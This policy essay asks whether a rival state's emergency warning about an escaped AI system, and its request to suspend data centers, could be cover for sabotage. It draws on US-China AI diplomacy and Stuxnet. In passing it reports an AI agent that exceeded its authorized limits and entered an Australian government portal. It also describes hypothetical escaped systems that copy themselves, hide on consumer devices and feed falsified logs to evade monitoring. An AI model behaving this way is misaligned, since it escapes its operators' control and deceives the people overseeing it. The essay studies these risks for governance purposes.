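# Suspicion that emergency AI warnings are a pretext for sabotage by rivals

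## What the receiving government is asked to do and what it cannot see

An emergency AI warning is a message from one government to another that an AI system is causing, or is about to cause, serious harm outside human control. The sender may add a suspension request, which asks the receiver to switch off or isolate some or all of its AI infrastructure. This is mostly a technical matter between friendly states, but a rival also has to consider whether the warning is a pretext for disabling its computers.

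AI infrastructure means the data centers, chips, networks and power supply that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training is the long computation that produces a model, which is a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run a copy. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are more numerous, smaller and harder to notice than the sites that could have trained it.

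Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Published definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report in counting only cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The research organization RAND, whose wording Colgan and colleagues use, has a lower threshold. It counts cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. A receiving government could therefore accept that a system has escaped and still deny that the situation is severe enough to justify closing a data center.

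When a person misuses an AI system, or a program breaks, the authorities can order its owner to act. An escaped system may have no owner able to comply, so attention moves to the machines it runs on. Gruetzemacher's plan for containing such a system targets what it needs to keep operating, with data centers and networks among the top priorities. If these are abroad, Gruetzemacher writes, a government must either coordinate with the other country or violate its sovereignty. A government that asks another to suspend such facilities is trying to coordinate.

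### State A, state B and 72 hours

In a hypothetical case, state A tells state B that an AI system outside anyone's control has copied itself into B's data centers. A asks B to suspend those data centers for 72 hours so that B's engineers can find and delete the copies. A and B compete over AI, and neither lets the other inspect its chips.

No government appears to have made such a request publicly, based on press coverage up to early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none has been made, since a government with this kind of news would presumably use a private line. But parts of the example have happened. In June 2026, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI exceeded its authorized limits during research work and got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (UA.News, 2026) reports that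 the company did not tell the Australian authorities until September. Australia took the portal offline, and the report mentions no request from Washington to do so.

In the closest precedent for a cross-border shutdown, a government cut off foreign access to its own country's AI. On June 12, 2026, the White House barred foreign nationals from using the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, citing national security, and Anthropic suspended access to them worldwide. Washington lifted the ban later that month. The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio on AI tech 'kill switch' talk* quotes a European lawmaker, Christophe Grudler, who took the episode as proof that the United States holds "a real 'kill-switch'" and is willing to use it. In July, the State Department sent its diplomats talking points to counter that interpretation. The countries involved were mostly allies, and the United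 States had only interrupted access to an American product. A government asking a rival to switch off its own machines would start with much less goodwill.

Washington and Beijing are developing an official alert channel that would cover serious incidents with each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking whether the channel's text defines an incident.

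### Whether B could comply, and whether it would help

Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses to an escaped system. Someone detects it; the developer or cloud provider disconnects it and revokes its credentials; the developer shuts down the model; the data center operator shuts down the facility; the authorities force a network disconnection; and finally someone cuts the grid power. A's request begins at the fourth step. The data center operator may be unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time. Cutting the grid power might not stop the system either, because on-site backup kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The paper concludes that if the United States had to stop a system this way tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly and lawfully.

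Other countries have gaps too. South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order an operator to end a violation, but only after an investigation, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that the Act creates no new power to halt a running system. The same paper describes China's stop provisions as tools of information control. B's leaders might therefore fully believe the warning and still miss the deadline, and A would have to decide whether the delay was deliberate.

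Suppose B complies. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the off-switch argument assumes that people identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A's message offers B assurance only on the first two. If copies of the AI are only in a few known data centers, shutting them down is fairly simple. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also considers a worse case, in which many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. B could then shut down every site on A's list and still miss most of the copies.

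The 72-hour period may also need to be extended. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from neutralizing it, and argues that lifting containment too early would recreate the original problem. A capable system might hide parts of itself on consumer devices, watch the news for signs that restrictions are easing, and then restart. An honest A that learns at hour 70 that B's search is unfinished will ask for more time, as would a dishonest A.

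### Four possible senders

The government behind A's message may be telling the truth with no ulterior aim. It may be telling the truth while also seeking an advantage, which makes the message an opportunistic warning. It may believe what it says and be wrong, or it may be lying.

| Sender | Is an escaped system in B's data centers? | Does A believe so? | Is A after an advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
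| Truthful, no ulterior aim | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truthful but opportunistic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sincerely mistaken | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Lying | No | No | Yes |

All four kinds of sender could send B the same message, word for word. A liar will imitate an honest sender because that is most likely to work. The opportunist has no reason to mention what it hopes to gain, and the mistaken government believes its warning is true. If all four are about equally likely to send the message, its wording should barely change B's guess about which kind of sender A is.

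The possibility that the sender is simply mistaken is realistic but easy to overlook. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in the United States and China do not currently supply the information that an incident warning would need. No US federal law specifically requires these companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The Chinese state has wide authority over technology companies, but it divides supervision among several bodies and has no central agency that specializes in AI safety. A government that learns of its own companies' accidents late or in fragments can raise a false alarm in good faith.

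A person can accept a complaint as true and still distrust whoever amplifies it. In June 2026, for example, the American senator Tom Cotton asked the Department of Justice to investigate foreign influence on the opposition to data centers in the United States. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026), he granted that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, but argued that foreign adversaries could exploit those concerns to slow American AI. He alleged foreign influence but did not prove it.

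The size of the request is probably B's best clue that A is being opportunistic. If the copies are in two data centers and A asks B to close forty, A needs to explain the other thirty-eight. But Gruetzemacher thinks a serious incident is unlikely ever to require closing just two or three data centers, and expects the response to involve either a single site or a great many. A very large request may therefore be opportunistic or necessary.

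### What B can check

A could attach evidence to its warning, such as logs, the addresses of infected machines, or a digital fingerprint of the system's files. But good evidence from inside B's data centers can reveal how A obtained it, so even an honest A may hesitate to share it. A dishonest A can also forge logs.

That leaves B to search its own machines. If B finds an unexplained model running, it has a reason to act, though it still does not know who put the model there. If B finds nothing, the warning could be a lie, an honest mistake or a true report of a well-hidden system. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent on rented hardware breaks into a few hundred organizations over several weeks while feeding falsified logs to the firm that deployed it, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing. B could learn more by taking one suspect site offline and examining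 its disks by hand, which would also be much less disruptive than suspending every suspect site.

A also cannot see whether B has complied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that most methods for checking another state's claims about chips and data centers need years of research before anyone can use them, and that the simple ones, such as counting chips and installing cameras, require inspectors inside the building. Nobody will negotiate that access in 72 hours. B could therefore say it has complied and leave everything running. If B asked A to suspend its own data centers at the same time as a token of good faith, B could not verify that either.

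### What B loses if the warning is false

The most obvious loss is computing time. For a stock of 100,000 chips, 72 hours come to 7.2 million chip-hours, a little under one percent of a year's supply. Developers can usually resume an interrupted training run from a saved point, so this loss is tolerable if the shutdown really ends after three days. The damage to everything else that runs in those buildings could be greater. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes an outage of more than 13 hours at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, after an AI agent deleted and rebuilt one of the company's environments. The services that relied on it also went down. A is asking for an outage more than five times as long, across whole sites.

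B may also fear for its place in the race. President Trump said in November 2026, "Whoever wins SI, wins," using his administration's term for AI, super intelligence. He also said of data centers, "Don't shut them off." The Jakarta Post's *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad* (2026) shows that he was arguing against a slowdown in data center construction at home, not discussing foreign warnings, but a leader with that outlook will still see a suspension as losing ground to rivals. Replacement capacity may also be hard to find. In the same week, Washington began to require a US license for any data center in the world that supplies large volumes of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. If B were China, its firms could not simply rent computing power abroad to replace what they lost during the three-day suspension.

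By watching a suspension, A could also learn which sites shut down and in what order, how long the backup power lasts, which facilities B quietly exempts, and who has the authority to give the order. Scher and Thiergart consider secret data centers hard to detect from outside. A suspension would reveal some of them to A and show it how B's sites could be shut down.

The last item is security during the outage. If A has planned an attack, 72 hours is more than enough time to carry it out. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's account of a China-aligned group that used an AI-driven tool and went from first targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. In another case, an AI agent went from searching for exposed passwords to stealing data in five minutes. The victims' systems were running in both cases, and attackers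 can't break into machines that are off. B is therefore exposed through whatever systems stay on while the monitoring tools that normally guard them are down with the suspended data centers.

But if B ignores a true warning, it could lose control of an AI system, which the International AI Safety Report defines as a situation where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. How B should weigh that error against acting on a false warning depends on how likely the warning is to be true and how large each loss would be.

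### Three views of the suspicion

On one view, B's suspicion is justified, because states have used safety and security as cover for sabotage before and a careful government plans for it. On another, it is a misjudgment, because rivals also send true warnings and governments that dismiss them suffer as a result. A third view is that rivalry itself produces the suspicion, so B would suspect A even if both acted in good faith throughout.

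They disagree about how often safety claims between rivals have been a cover in the past, and how often dismissed warnings have turned out to be accurate. They also disagree about whether B can judge the content of a warning separately from the character of its sender, and whether A's motives should matter once the danger is real. If rivalry is to blame, there is a further question of whether more honest leaders would solve the problem or whether A and B need a way to check each other that doesn't depend on trust.

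## How Washington and Beijing have read each other's AI warnings

When Xi Jinping met President Biden near San Francisco in 2023, he seemed serious about setting up an emergency line between their governments for AI. The talks that followed began in Geneva in 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese officials saw those controls as another attempt to hold their country back.

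Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security advisor, told the newspaper that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap." A suspension request would be an extreme case. Sullivan also gave a second explanation, that Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task, so loss of control seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how China used AI. Evidence in a warning may change the minds of officials who think the danger is remote, but officials who expect a trap will distrust the evidence too.

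Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese side was so unconcerned. He notes that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that the heads of China's top labs complain openly about their shortage of computing power. The Los Angeles Times reports that American negotiators worry about a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by claiming to be behind, as they believe it did when China joined the World Trade Organization. Some Americans therefore suspect that China's lack of alarm is a tactic, a suspicion the Chinese also hold about American alarm.

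The named witnesses are all American, and a Chinese delegate might describe the meeting differently. The effort continued afterward, and in November 2024, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's output, which gives the new model much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. In April 2026, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models in "industrial-scale campaigns" and of deliberately stripping out the safeguards. The Los Angeles Times notes that the office did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this.

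The American position had hardened by September 8, when three agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. It also accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The April complaint had raised missing safeguards as a safety concern, but the reported exchange in September was about theft and market power.

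### Amodei's essay and the Chinese replies

Four days after that accusation, the head of Anthropic called on the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading AI company. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

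Amodei also wanted to keep China behind in AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China." He also called for action against smuggling and against Chinese firms' remote use of data centers abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backed measures against model theft and unauthorized distillation. Yet he accepted that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China."

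The next day, an editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China." On Monday, September 14, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI. The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony."

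The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as decisive for national security and the future of civilization.

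These replies mostly attack Amodei's terms and motives and say little about whether AI agents could escape control. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* connects Guo's criticism with what Amodei had written about China, so "fearmongering" was not necessarily a denial of the danger.

Stan observes that China's commerce ministry answered one executive's personal essay as if the White House had issued it. The ministry was wrong about the slowdown, which President Trump had dismissed the day before, but it had a point about chips, because restricting their sale to China was already American policy. At least one Western commentator made a similar mistake about China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, although it came from the newspaper's editorial.

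### What an essay without the chip provisions would have shown

Chinese officials called Amodei's proposal containment, but he had asked for a slowdown and chip provisions together. Their response is therefore only weak evidence of whether they distrust any such warning from an American AI company or objected to the chip provisions. Their response to a request for a slowdown alone would have been better evidence.

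But leaving the provisions out wouldn't have been a clean test, because Anthropic's views on China were already public. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urged Americans "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up." A Chinese official who knew this could have thought that chips were left out only to be tactful.

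An offer to relax the restrictions would have been more persuasive, since an author who only wanted to hold China back would not make it. But Amodei had another reason not to make it, because he believes that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that this belief limits how far he thinks democratic countries can slow down. Someone who sincerely held both beliefs would write the essay he wrote, but someone who cared only about the lead might write it too. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated the combination, calling for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls."

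Two episodes come close to testing how Beijing responds when Washington raises AI safety without mentioning chips. In Geneva, the Americans raised loss of control and the Chinese side brought up chips, which suggests that leaving chips out of a warning doesn't keep them out of the discussion. On September 20, 2026, the United States said it had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The announced terms included no condition on chips, and China agreed within a week. This is some evidence that Beijing will accept a safety proposal from Washington that leaves Chinese computing power alone. It doesn't show that Beijing would accept a slowdown on the same terms, because a slowdown would require China to give up far more than an alert system does.

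Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the Chinese view to the Associated Press. If the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

### American suspicion of China

Trump objected that the slowdown would help China. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on September 13 he blamed the warnings about AI on unidentified "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen." The next day, he complained in a social media post of a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). *ஏஐ தொழில்நுட்பத்தின் வேகத்தை கட்டுப்படுத்தனும்*, in the Tamil newspaper Maalaimalar, adds that Trump claimed in the post that the conspiracy also targeted data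 centers and that China was the only country it would please.

Within two days, Chinese state media had called Amodei's plan a scheme against China, and the American president had called the campaign for a slowdown a gift to China. The Chinese side objected to the chip restrictions, which would make it harder for China to catch up, and the president objected to the slowdown, which would reduce the American lead. Both governments suspected that the part of the plan that would hurt them was meant to do so.

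The claim that China is behind the opposition to American data centers is older than Trump's post. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the opposition was not "organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money." Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data center planned for Utah, claimed to have found "two cells" in the state working for the Chinese government. According to one of the groups he accused, a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah, he had spoken of millions from the Chinese Communist Party. *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR carried by Michigan Public, examined the group's tax documents. The group took in about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in each year of the previous decade.

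Industry groups made a broader claim, that China and its proxies were driving waves of hostile posts on social media. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reports that the groups admitted they couldn't say precisely how many. Their examples came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and one of them repeated a story that American newspapers had covered.

The best evidence of Chinese involvement in the opposition to data centers comes from OpenAI. The company banned a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers while posing as Americans. A private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients probably ran the accounts. OpenAI concluded that the posts had little effect, and Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations, said that the debate "existed already." That conclusion is more credible because OpenAI needs data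 centers and would benefit if the public blamed China for the opposition.

Darren Linvill, whose group at Clemson University tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR "we haven't found much" evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort. He could not rule out secret payments, but saw no need for them when real people already held these opinions. A Gallup survey in May found that 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities. Someone in China did try to influence the debate, but nobody has publicly shown that a coordinated campaign exists or that the opposition depends on one. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, still asked for a briefing on whether the government sees evidence of Chinese influence in the debate, according to Michigan Public.

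Chinese officials were responding to a warning from an American, whereas the Americans were responding mainly to other Americans and looking for signs that China was behind them. Neither case involved an official warning from one government to the other, so the two cases show only how each government might receive one.

### The incident channel

In late September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "SI," for super intelligence, and said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

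Neither text explains in any detail what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like June's breach of the Australian health portal would probably meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

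Triolo added that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and then probably technical staff to handle the alerts. Without such a rule in the United States, an American official might have nothing to send until a company chose to report an incident.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the two sides need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities to use the channel, and don't have to trust each other first. He thinks named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help clarify each side's intentions early in a crisis. But the channel only works if officials answer when the other side calls. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Even when a call gets through, the other side may not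 believe it. The Straits Times reports that the researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November, considered a case in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He found it unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated for the United States, was fairly restrained about the channel. In a November 10 speech, he said it should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

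Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Trump said some minimal safeguards would be positive. When a reporter asked what these might be, he answered that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day in Washington, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details about their content or timing.

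As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published a list of triggers, named the people at each end of the line, or said what a government must do once it receives an alert. The last omission matters most for suspension requests. One government could send such a request to the other through the channel within minutes, but the announced terms don't oblige the recipient to investigate, reply or switch anything off.

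The next opportunity to fill these gaps is the G20 summit in Miami in December, which had not yet taken place early that month. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the two leaders to meet again there. Their private meeting may matter more than the official agenda. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington was hollowing out the agenda and treating the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

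### Sincere belief or bargaining position

A government may express suspicion because it feels it or because doing so might win it something. There is decent evidence of bargaining on the Chinese side. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation answered a safety concern with a complaint about chips, on which it wanted concessions. Xi had wanted an emergency line for AI only a year earlier, which makes it harder to believe that his diplomats thought such emergencies purely theoretical. The commerce ministry attacked "technological hegemony" less than two weeks before China agreed to the incident channel.

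Trump's position shifted just as quickly, from talk of a "sick conspiracy" on September 14 to an agreement with Xi later that month and "joint guardrails" in November. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such talks. If so, his suspicion of AI warnings depends partly on how far ahead he thinks the United States is. Many of the wealthy Americans who blame China for the opposition to data centers have also invested in AI, which gives them a motive to make this claim whether or not they believe it.

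There is also evidence that the suspicion is sincere. Sullivan, who oversaw the American side of the diplomacy and could easily have dismissed the Chinese attitude as a tactic, described it as a natural reaction. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the same Saturday as Amodei's. The Korea Times reports that he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. He also warned that American AI could find software vulnerabilities at scale, with "serious risks" for China's critical infrastructure. As reported, he wasn't replying to Amodei and didn't ask for any concession on chips. After Shenzhen, Bessent made a similar claim about China. Al Bayan's *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر* reports his view that American labs must keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models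 used in cyberattacks.

These statements were public or came from people who later spoke to the press, so they aren't conclusive evidence of what either leadership believes in private. Both governments probably fear falling behind and exaggerate their doubts about the danger when it suits them. The sender of a warning may face much the same difficulty whether those doubts are sincere or exaggerated. A Chinese official who recommends switching off data centers at Washington's request would have to explain why the request isn't from the "Cold War playbook," even if that phrase began as a negotiating line.

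### Xi's warnings and the refusal to slow down

By November 2026, the roles of 2024 had partly reversed, with China's leader now raising the issue of loss of control. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI.

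Xi could mean what he said, even though two months earlier his government had attacked a proposal to slow AI down. The slowdown that Chinese officials rejected would have kept China in second place. The Straits Times describes their position as taking AI safety seriously while objecting to measures that could stop China from catching up. A leader who feared losing control of AI could hold that position, particularly if he thought the riskiest systems were American.

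Xi also gives up little by making these statements. They commit China to nothing specific, and they support his campaign for a global framework for governing AI, in which China would have a prominent place. The agreements so far don't show whether he would make a real sacrifice. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, the dialogue, the incident channel and the spoken agreement on military decisions don't restrict either country's chips or data centers. Trump has not made such a sacrifice either.

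A suspension request would also hold back the country that complied, though much less than a slowdown would. Shutting down named sites for 72 hours would not lock China into its current place in the race, provided the sites came back on. If the United States sent the request to China, it could quote Xi's own statement about human control, and his officials would find it harder to call the danger academic, as they did in Geneva. They could still ask why the Americans had chosen those data centers.

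## The case for suspicion: Stuxnet and safety work used as cover

Those officials could cite precedents. The United States, reportedly together with Israel, secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in a way that Iranian engineers could mistake for equipment failure. American intelligence agencies have also used UN weapons inspections to spy and a vaccination campaign to look for a fugitive.

The case for suspicion joins these two kinds of precedent. If states disguise sabotage as malfunction, A could have caused a strange failure in B's data centers that looks like an AI system misbehaving. B also can't trust a warning just because it is about safety if states use protective work as cover. B should therefore expect both, perhaps together, with A causing or inventing the trouble and then offering advice on how to deal with it. The argument holds even if most warnings are true, as long as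 A is capable of such a lie when B has a lot to lose and little time to check.

### How Stuxnet worked

Stuxnet is malware that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010. Neither the American nor the Israeli government has officially admitted responsibility. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analyzed the code and found two separate attacks.

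Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to enrich it. Iran's model, the IR-1, came from an obsolete European design and broke often. Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they broke, and by installing a protection system that closed valves around any failing centrifuge so the others could keep running. Closing off several at once made the gas pressure rise, so Iran added more valves to release the excess.

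The first attack took over this protection system. The malicious code placed itself between the plant's sensors and its control program and recorded 21 seconds of normal readings. It then shut valves so that gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out. While the pressure climbed, the code replayed these readings in a loop, so both the control room screens and the automatic alarms received normal values. It also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, which kept the release valves shut.

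The attackers could have let the pressure rise until the gas turned solid, wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at a time, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to strain the rotors, the spinning parts, so they would break early, possibly long after the attack had ended. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this version was apparently active by late 2007 and could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

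The second attack, from 2009, sped the rotors up from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed, which took fifty minutes. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds, and this can break them.

Langner found that this attack did not also play back recorded readings, though many accounts claim it did. The code suspended the plant's control program, so any screen showing rotor speed would have kept the last value from before the attack. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen number would have looked right. Staff in the centrifuge hall might still have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

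According to Langner, the attackers showed this restraint because Iran could easily replace lost centrifuges. In the summer of 2010, it was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock. Destroying every running machine would have delayed Iran by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet. Slow damage had the added advantage of confusing Iran's engineers about their own plant and making them look incompetent.

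Large computing clusters have frequent hardware faults, and AI models often behave in ways their developers can't explain. A saboteur could hide damage among these problems, as the attackers did among routine faults at Natanz. If A then told B that an escaped AI system had caused a series of strange failures, B would have reason to consider whether A had caused them instead.

### How much damage it did

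The usual figure of 1,000 destroyed centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a preliminary assessment for the same institute. It draws on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The reports showed that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. The trouble was concentrated in one section of the plant, where Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of 18 groups.

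The reports do not say why the centrifuges broke. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year, or roughly 870 machines at the plant's peak. Iran therefore seems to have lost more than a normal year's worth in a few months. Albright and colleagues considered bad manufacturing, but it didn't explain why the machines had run so long before failing. They called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" but said that questions remained.

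By October 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) was more confident, stating without qualification that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. Two years later, Langner still thought that the problems the IAEA reported could in theory have had a completely different cause, because nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers were infected. The estimate is plausible, but it is a count of replaced machines, and the malware's role in their replacement is inferred.

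Iran's output of enriched uranium rose in the months when the centrifuges broke, though it stayed well below what the machines were designed to produce. In an update quoted by the Iran Times, the institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. It added that the loss of centrifuges might matter more than it seemed, because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in all.

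In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that Stuxnet suggests cyber weapons mainly benefit states that are already strong, and even those only marginally. In his view, building such a weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defense more feasible, than most people assume. Many people had taken Stuxnet as proof of the opposite, that cyberattacks favor the attacker and let weak states threaten strong ones.

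If Lindsay is right, B has less to fear from secret cyber sabotage than Stuxnet's fame suggests. But Stuxnet's small effect is poor evidence that the attackers meant little harm, particularly if Langner is right that they held back on purpose. Lindsay's point about complexity could also make B more suspicious of warnings. Langner believes that Stuxnet's developers must have tested it on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. A government that wants a rival's data centers shut down, and finds sabotage this difficult, might prefer to send a false warning, which needs only a message and perhaps some forged logs.

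Stuxnet was also part of a wider pattern of sabotage against Iran. Langner notes that saboteurs had earlier supplied Iran with manipulated mechanical and electrical parts. An announcement for a later talk by Lindsay at the Hertie School describes Stuxnet as part of two decades of discreet campaigns. In 2021, a blackout hit Natanz. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports Albright's view that a sudden loss of both main and backup power would have destroyed some centrifuges, because they have to slow down gradually.

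A sudden power cut is likewise riskier for a data center than a planned shutdown, because operators can save their work before a planned one. A is asking B to carry out the suspension itself, so B could at least avoid that kind of damage.

### Whether the attackers could have called it off

Langner also observes, in a point that bears directly on emergency AI warnings, that the attackers had no technical means of ending the attack. The code contained nothing that would disable it on an infected controller. In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers that the attackers had used to monitor and modify the malware, but it kept running. Someone would have had to reload every controller with clean code, which the attackers could not do, Langner writes, "short of a friendly phone call to Natanz or Tehran."

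If they had made the call, Iran would have received a true warning from an enemy about software that its makers could no longer control. The caller would have been asking Iran's engineers to interfere with the controls of their most sensitive plant. Tehran would have had excellent reasons to suspect another trick, and if it had acted on that suspicion, the damage would have continued.

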